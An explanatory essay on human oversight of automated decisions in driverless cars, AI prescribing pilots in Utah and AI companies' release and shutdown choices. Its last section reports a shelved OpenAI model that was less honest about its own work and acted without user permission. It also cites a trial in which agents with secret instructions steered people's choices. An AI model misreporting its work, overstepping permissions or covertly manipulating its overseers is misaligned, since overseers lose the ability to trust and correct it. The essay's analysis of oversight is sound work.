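| 3 | Drives in stated conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in stated conditions | Nothing, as long as those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives anywhere, in all conditions | Nothing |

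Carmakers sell many Level 2 systems. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars don't exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, summarises its own study.

A car at a lower level of automation can be more capable than one at a higher level. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace can be Level 4, while a car that steers itself across a continent is only Level 2 if somebody has to watch it. The level doesn't measure whether that person is actually watching.

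### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo's driverless cars began as a Google project in 2009. For years, trained employees sat behind the wheel and took over when the car made a mistake. California makes companies report these takeovers. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, counts more than 9 million test miles by all companies in the year to November 2025.

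Fewer takeovers per mile may mean that the software has improved, but a company can also lower the rate by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Some takeovers are false overrides, meaning the car would have coped without them.

In 2018, California gave Waymo a permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel (Billington, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, 2018). The company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and now operates in 15 American cities. It prepares for expansion with trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The last step is to remove the human supervisors from the cars, which Waymo was about to do in San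 Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver in July 2026 (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026).

Some humans still help driverless cars remotely. If a delivery van half blocks a street and the software can't determine whether to wait or go round, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path. The software still controls the steering and brakes. This works for problems that can wait a few seconds, but it would be a poor way to avoid a collision, because the worker would first have to understand the scene through a video link that may lag.

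The decision to remove the first human drivers can't have been based on driverless crash rates, because there were no driverless miles yet. Waymo decides whether its software is ready using a "safety case", a formal argument, backed by test results, that the remaining risk is reasonable. It later checks that judgement against the crash record. Something like a safety case is unavoidable before the first driverless trips, but it means that the company with the most to gain also does most of the assessing.

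### Crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

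Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had about 3.

The comparison relies on an estimate that people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles (0.68 × 3.77), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo adjusts for which parts of a city its cars drive in but not for the time of day, and its main cities get hardly any snow. Its record is also too short to show much about deaths alone. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three in 271 million miles.

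IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion, using stricter rules about which crashes to count. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage.

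Together, these figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the city streets they serve. The figures don't cover other companies' cars.

### Freeways and school buses

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have recently had trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

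Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market after the ban. It had already paused them in May and filed a recall describing more than a dozen similar incursions. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Meanwhile, it is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless cars still operate as normal on surface streets.

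This is how reliability-based oversight ought to work. The human came back only for the one type of road where the software had failed, and can leave again once the software improves. The DMV's caution seems reasonable while the same fault keeps recurring, because road workers have little protection from a car that ignores their cones. Judged only by results, the restriction could still be a mistake, since nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and passengers who now take a taxi on the freeway could be in more danger. Waymo's published comparison can't settle whether they are.

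School buses are another case where a good average can mislead. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars drove past some of these buses, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator, opened a query into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

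Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing. A car could pass a hundred stopped school buses without hitting a child, and its crash rate would look perfect. Regulators therefore need to look at dangerous behaviour as well as crashes, especially where the worst outcome is rare.

### When the driver only supervises

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so keeping a human in the driver's seat until the software is nearly perfect may not be the safest choice. IIHS notes that people lose focus because the task is monotonous, and that many come to trust the system too much. Trained employees can lose focus too. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone.

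A crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows how little a supervising driver may see. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs it from the car's records. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. A Honda had stopped in the same lane, and a car ahead of the Ford swerved around it just in time. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

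In the last five seconds the Ford's driver looked mostly at the console screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The car was travelling about 33 metres a second, or 167 metres in five seconds. An attentive driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard could have stopped in about 130 metres, though the car ahead may have hidden the Honda for part of that time.

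Ford had installed a camera to detect this kind of inattention, but it rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so a driver could look away almost constantly without getting a warning.

The cruise control also had a limitation that the driver may not have known about. Ford had designed it not to brake for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake for no reason. The owner's manual didn't specifically say this, so Ford was relying on the driver to compensate for a limitation it knew about but hadn't clearly explained to him. The separate emergency braking system was switched on but didn't detect the Honda. The NTSB named the driver's distraction and overreliance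 on the driver-assistance system as the probable cause, and the system's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing cause.

At Level 3, the driver has to take over only when the car requests it, but may be slow to do so. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. Those who had been reading took a median of about six seconds, and the slowest took more than twenty. People would probably respond faster in an emergency, but they could take the wheel before they understood the traffic around them. A Level 3 car therefore has to detect trouble early and keep driving safely while it waits. A car that can do that reliably, and stop safely if nobody responds, is close to Level 4.

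A driver's oversight of the car doesn't necessarily get better as the software does. A driver who has to correct the car every few minutes stays alert, but probably won't if it needs correcting only once a year.

### What a perfect driver would leave undecided

To apply the perfect-system test, suppose a car drove at least as well as the best human in every condition. The worries about construction zones and inattentive supervisors would disappear. Some people would still want to drive because they enjoy it, which is a reason not to ban human drivers but doesn't justify stopping other people from riding in driverless cars. Taxi drivers could reasonably object to losing their jobs, but that doesn't mean passengers are owed a human driver. It is hard to find a reason to require a human driver that would still apply to such a car.

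The test still leaves people some choices about the rules. Even the best driver sometimes can't avoid a child who runs out from behind a van, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A car that crawled past every parked van would hit fewer children but make journeys slower. Better software can ease this trade-off, but it can't determine how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

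Whether a driverless car counts as safer than a human also depends on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose careful drivers have 1 crash per million miles, while drunk or distracted drivers have 11 and account for a tenth of all miles. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 1.5 would beat that average but crash 50% more often than a careful driver, who could fairly object to being switched to it.

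A fleet could also make a city safer overall while putting some people at greater risk. For example, it might cut total injuries from 100 to 60 but raise those among cyclists from 10 to 15. Waymo's figures give no sign of this so far. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. But a company that earns its money from passengers has some reason to put them first. German law already bars a driverless car's software from giving people's lives different weight based on personal characteristics, such as age, when the car can't avoid endangering somebody's life.

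These are choices for the public, but they don't require a human to make individual driving decisions. A parliament, for example, can decide how safe a car must be without judging whether it should have braked on a given occasion. People can set the limits in advance and revise them after seeing how the car behaves, as in the emergency-braking example from Baum and Laux.

### Who decides under British law

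The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes this division unusually clear. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles and put it before Parliament. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. That benchmark is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The Act doesn't specify how to share risk between passengers and cyclists, so the statement would have to.

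The government then authorises particular vehicles to drive themselves in stated places and circumstances, which gives the operational design domain legal force. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. The Act makes it a crime for that company to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, and a senior manager who consents to this can also be prosecuted.

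A person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car is its "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. If it asks her to take over, it must give her enough time and be able to cope safely if she doesn't respond. She becomes responsible again once she takes control or that time runs out. Where nobody in the car has this role, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer compensate victims and lets it recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that the software was faulty.

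Under these rules, the driver of a car like the one in San Antonio would get no immunity, because BlueCruise needs constant supervision and so isn't self-driving. That is harsh on the driver, since people are bad at this kind of supervision, but it stops a carmaker from selling a car as self-driving while leaving the driver responsible for its mistakes.

In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. California has been filling gaps in its rules as problems arise. Under regulations the DMV approved in April 2026, police can cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order their cars to leave an area within two minutes. Firefighters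 who need a robotaxi moved have to be able to reach a person by phone, even if the car doesn't need a human driver.

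## Medical diagnosis and prescribing

Utah is taking doctors out of some prescribing decisions in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software prescribes acne creams to adults who have not seen a doctor. A patient consents, answers a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. About 15 minutes later she gets a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

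The doctors do less as the pilot goes on:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out.
2. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software passed to a human.

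Nolla can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing.

From the second stage on, most patients will have their prescription before a doctor reviews it. This is tolerable for acne, because a doctor who finds a mistake a week later can tell the patient to stop using the cream, but it would be unacceptable for a drug whose first dose could kill someone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the software may choose only among low-risk creams and gels, and must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. If a patient has a severe reaction, doctors go back to approving every prescription in advance.

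### What a hundred patients can show

Suppose the doctors find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the software's true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. This result would therefore be fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 1%, since software with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes in 100 cases 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if *n* cases contain no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is 0.6% for 500 cases.

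The pilot's actual requirement of 95% agreement is much looser, since it allows five disagreements among 100 patients. If doctors would disagree with 8% of the software's prescriptions in the long run, the software would still have about an 18% chance of passing.

Six hundred patients in the first two stages are also too few to reliably reveal a rare but serious harm. If one patient in 1,000 would have a serious reaction that a careful doctor would have prevented, there is a 55% chance that none of the 600 would have one.

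The monthly sample is better for detecting when a system gets worse. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors check 100 of them, and a software update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. If the doctors investigate whenever a sample contains at least three errors, they have a 58% chance of noticing the change in the first month. They would also investigate needlessly in about 8% of months when the error rate was still 1%, which seems acceptable.

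In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser also cites more than 10,000 cases tested in advance. The company says clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). But agreement rates are as poor a guide here as in a benefits office. The state could learn more by planting a few wrong prescriptions among those the doctors review and seeing whether they catch them.

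### The dispute over repeat prescriptions

Utah's first AI prescribing pilot, run by Doctronic, only renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. It covers 190 common drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

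Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that prescription renewals often need individual judgment, such as whether a blood test is overdue or a new drug interacts with the old one. Utah's family physicians called human involvement "still necessary to truly guarantee appropriate healthcare" (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). These are good objections to careless automation, but they are about reliability and would not apply to software that never missed such problems.

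After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Because doctors were still approving everything, the lack of incidents is little evidence of how the software would do alone.

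The state has since fixed a statistical weakness in the pilot. Doctronic originally needed only 250 prescriptions in total, barely more than one per drug, before doctors could stop approving renewals in advance. Now each group of drugs has to reach 250 separately. If doctors found no errors in a group's 250 prescriptions, the group's true error rate would probably be below 1.2%.

Doctronic also gave regulators a comparison in which its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Medical Economics (2026). The four mismatches are consistent with a long-run mismatch rate of about 0.2% to 2%. Treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription, so it is hard to know how well the result applies to renewals.

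### When a doctor's review pays

Whether a doctor's review is worth having, given that she will also make some false overrides, depends on five quantities:

- *e*, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the share of those errors that she catches and corrects
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns
- *L*, the cost of a wrong result, whoever causes it
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one case.

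Review pays if

*e* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the doctor catches 60% of the system's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs, a wrong result costs $1,000, and a review costs $5. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, catching errors saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $30 a case, and false overrides cost 0.95 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $19. The gain is $11 a case, or $6 after paying for the review. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, catching errors saves $6 a case and false overrides cost $19.80. The loss is $13.80 a case, or $18.80 after paying for the review.

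A doctor's review breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 4%. Making the review quicker hardly changes this, since even a review that took no time would do net harm at error rates below 3.2%. When the AI rarely errs, wrongly overriding it matters far more than the time the doctor spends.

The result is very sensitive to the costs. A wrong acne cream probably does much less than $1,000 of harm. If the harm is $100, the break-even error rate rises to about 11%, so it may well be right to stop checking every acne prescription. But if missing a dangerous drug interaction costs $50,000, while a false override only delays treatment and costs $200, review is worth its cost whenever the system misses an interaction in more than about one in 3,300 cases.

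The doctor may also catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves, like a driver supervising a reliable car. If the doctor caught 30% of errors instead of 60%, and the system was wrong 5% of the time, the $11 gain in the first example would become a $4 loss.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) attributes false overrides partly to people trusting the system too little or being too confident in themselves. But false overrides are also hard to avoid when the system is better than the reviewer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of software that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. Suppose that out of 100 patients, both are right about 75, only the software is right about 15, only the doctor is right about 5, and both are wrong about 5. If the doctor always follows her own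 view, 80 patients are diagnosed correctly, the same as without the software. If she overrode the software only when she was right, 95 would be. To do that, she needs some clue to when the software is wrong, such as a symptom the patient mentioned only to her.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a doctor

Sometimes the system can provide that clue through *deferral*, in which it decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a human.

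Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, but 41 of them are among the 100 cases it marks as uncertain. With the same doctor and costs as before, the value of reviewing the marked cases and the value of reviewing the rest are easy to calculate.

| | Errors | Saved by catching errors | Lost to false overrides | Cost of review | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 confident cases | 9 | $5,400 | $17,820 | $4,500 | −$16,920 |
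| 100 uncertain cases | 41 | $24,600 | $1,180 | $500 | +$22,920 |
| All 1,000 cases | 50 | $30,000 | $19,000 | $5,000 | +$6,000 |

Having the doctor review only the uncertain cases is worth almost four times as much as the $6,000 from reviewing every case, and the doctor is also likely to stay more alert.

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which grew out of work on machines that read printed characters. A machine should decide a case itself only if its chance of being wrong is lower than the cost of a referral divided by the cost of a mistake. If a referral costs $50 and a mistake costs $1,000, the ratio is 0.05, so the machine should decide only when it is more than 95% sure.

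Chow's rule works only if the machine's confidence is accurate. It also applies the same penalty to every referral, although a doctor may be no better than the machine at cases where the machine's confidence is low. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag addressed this second problem in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) by training a system on cases that include both the right answer and a human expert's decision, so that it learns to hand over the cases the expert is likely to get right.

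Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google tried a related method on past British mammograms. They reported in 2023 that it would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by two-thirds.

Another current method is conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a human chooses if it has several. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that limiting the human to these answers makes the final decisions more accurate on some tasks. But the 95% is an average over cases like those used to set up the system, so the set could still leave out the right answer for most patients in a small or unfamiliar group.

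In Utah's pilots, the AI refers patients to humans mainly according to fixed rules. Nolla's software must not treat a pregnant patient, however confident it is. This is sensible because a confident system can be wrong, but the rule works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and says so. The state also requires companies to treat a referral to a human as the software working correctly, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients. These terms matter because doctors' time is expensive and Nolla charges $4.99 a month.

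### Doctors with and without AI

The formula requires measurements of how well people work with AI, and these vary a lot. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Humans with AI did better than humans alone, but on average somewhat worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Only some experiments were medical, and all used AI systems that are now old.

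Later studies of doctors mostly fit this pattern. Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors 302 difficult published cases and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The doctors' lists included the right diagnosis in about 34% of cases without help, 44% with search engines and other references, and 52% with a language model from Google. The model's own lists included it in 59%, so doctors did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone.

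Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) found no such loss when they tested treatment decisions instead of diagnosis. They randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 or ordinary references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case, but did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Automation bias can still cause a large share of errors. Bauer cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

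In Kenya, Robert Korom and colleagues from the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI studied the reverse arrangement, in which AI checks the clinician. They compared clinicians with and without a tool that warned them when their notes suggested a mistake. Over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in 2025, those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who rated a sample of the visits. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the design is promising because the clinician forms a view before the AI comments on it.

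The best evidence on deferral comes from breast screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. In the final results, published in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be chance, but the results are good evidence that the reduced checking did no harm. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if no radiologist did.

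A clinic that uses AI for routine cases and leaves only the hard ones to its doctors may slowly make them worse at those hard cases. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In the procedures they did without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28% before they started using it to 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something other than lost skill, such as a change in the number of patients, may explain the fall.

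### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors were right in 22% of cases without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, as 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On emergency cases from American hospitals, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

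This test was fairer than the one Microsoft described in 2025 because the doctors could use references. In the earlier test, 21 generalists who could not look anything up scored 19.9% (The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). But the doctors still worked alone, and hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams, who weren't part of the comparison. Сизов (2026) attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models rather than the panel (*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). If anything, that makes the result more important, since anyone can use those models.

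The larger limitation is that the patients were simulated, so the study could not measure whether anyone got better (EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026)). Real patients forget some things and describe others badly. In an experiment Andrew Bean and colleagues published in 2026, chatbots working from written scenarios identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but members of the public who consulted the same chatbots did so in less than 35%. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should be much more informative.

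To apply the review formula, we would need to know what happens when a doctor checks MAI-DxO's answers. A generalist who is right 36% of the time will usually be making a mistake when overruling a system that is right 83% of the time, though a specialist might not be. The study gives strong reason to doubt that an ordinary doctor's check makes diagnoses of this kind more accurate, but it doesn't rule out that some doctors' checks would.

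### The patient's consent

A prescription involves the patient as well as the doctor, and her consent is needed however accurate an AI system is. An adult who can understand the choice may refuse a treatment even if it is the best one for her. Even if a system could predict with certainty that a cream would clear a woman's skin, she could still refuse it because she would rather have spots than two months of peeling.

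In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the risks that matter to them. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, was not told that she had a 9–10% risk of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. Her doctor tended not to mention this risk because women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The choice was Montgomery's to make, even if the doctor was right about caesareans in general.

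This requirement passes the perfect-system test, but it protects the patient's decision, not the doctor's. Software could explain the risks of a cream, probably more patiently than a busy doctor, and the patient could then agree or refuse. Some patients will want to hear bad news from a person, and Susienka's argument about doctors and patients supports that preference. Utah's rule that patients can ask for a human at any time, without giving a reason, seems a good way to respect that preference without requiring a doctor for everyone.

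A patient's consent can't replace the check either. Countries require prescriptions for some drugs because most people can't judge the risks themselves, and ticking a consent box doesn't teach a patient about drug interactions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with other parties bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the software. This rule is right because the company could otherwise treat its own mistakes as risks the patient had accepted.

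Patients also need to know what they are consenting to, and in Utah this changes from stage to stage. Two doctors see an early patient's prescription before she gets it, but probably no doctor will ever see a later patient's. Both prescriptions carry a licensed doctor's name, which gives the patient someone to hold responsible. But unless Nolla clearly explains the doctor's role, the patient may think that the doctor chose her treatment.

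An unconscious patient can't consent to treatment, so doctors often ask her family what she would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68% of the time. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed that a language model trained on a patient's own writing could help predict her wishes. This resembles the election by prediction, but the objection is much weaker here because nobody can ask the patient. A more accurate prediction also makes her more likely to get what she would have wanted. Once she can answer, her doctors must ask her, even if the model has never been wrong.

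## Release and shutdown decisions inside AI companies

Most people have no say over whether an AI company releases a model that could affect them, whereas a patient can refuse a cream that software has prescribed. They also have no say in the company's decisions to start large training runs, loosen oversight of its internal AI systems, or shut down models or training runs that have gone wrong. Humans still make these decisions, though AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do more and more of the work leading up to them.

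### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to Zeff (2026) in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

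Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely. That is a reason not to release it, but it doesn't settle who should decide. If the standard had been a fixed rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that does worse than its predecessor on a test of honesty, software could have applied it. Somebody would still have had to choose the rule and decide how much delay to accept in order to meet it.

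Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI also published guidelines for training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which 卜 summarises in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Before a major training run starts or continues, the team must argue in writing that it is safe, and a colleague must look for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time.

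Suppose three reviewers can each veto a run, and each misses 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly vetoes 5% of safe ones. If they judge independently, all three will miss a dangerous run 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, and at least one will block a safe run 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of the time. Those wrongful vetoes are worth accepting if a dangerous run could do much more harm than a delay. But if all three rely on the same AI-written summary, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and together could miss nearly 20% of dangerous runs.

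The guidelines already leave one decision to software, which is to pause a run if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time. This makes sense because a needless pause costs much less than letting a dangerous run continue. If the pause costs $2 million and the dangerous run costs $1 billion, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.2%. People can also restart the run later. Shutting down a model that hospitals already depend on would be a harder decision, because the shutdown could hurt someone.

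### How much AI agents already do

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses *handoff* to mean the gradual transfer of AI research and development to AI agents. The handoff is complete once agents develop their own successors and no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work.

Agents have taken on the largest role in carrying out the work. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

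Agents also do most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, automated checks review the records of what agents do, and people read about 50 of these records a week. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million records a week, so a human sees roughly one in every one to two million. As with mammograms, though, which cases reach a human matters more than how many do.

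Inside AI companies, decision-making has shifted to AI less than other work has. People still set the overall direction of research, and senior staff still decide whether to go ahead with a costly run or a release. But the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

In the 26% figure, Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make high-level decisions such as whether to deploy a model, so they go too far in taking the rise to mean that companies are increasingly handing those decisions over. A more worrying possibility is that the average hides some lines of research that could run with very little human direction. If a company had 100 lines of research with ten tasks each, Claude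 could reach 26% by leading two or three tasks in every line, or by leading every task in 26 of them.

Companies have a strong incentive to go further. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so they could finish in a fifth of the time without it. Release decisions currently add a much smaller delay. If a model takes 90 days to develop and managers take five days to decide whether to release it, the decision takes up about 5% of the total. If agents cut development to ten days, the same decision would take up a third of the total, and a company in a close race would be tempted to automate it too. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect the handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028.

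### A list of reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues propose that each company list the decisions it treats as non-delegable and report the list to the government or the public. They suggest that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set the reporting standard. The list might include:

- starting a costly training run
- deploying a model, whether inside the company or to the public
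- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- pausing development because of a safety assessment
- retiring or replacing a model.

Companies would also report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. They would have to show that the people who approve decisions use their own judgment, for instance by testing them with deliberately flawed proposals. These checks matter because AI agents can easily steer people. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

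The proposal is modest because it would not force a company to reserve any particular decision for humans. But outsiders would learn more from even a short list of reserved decisions than they know now. Anthropic has said it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it has not said which decisions.

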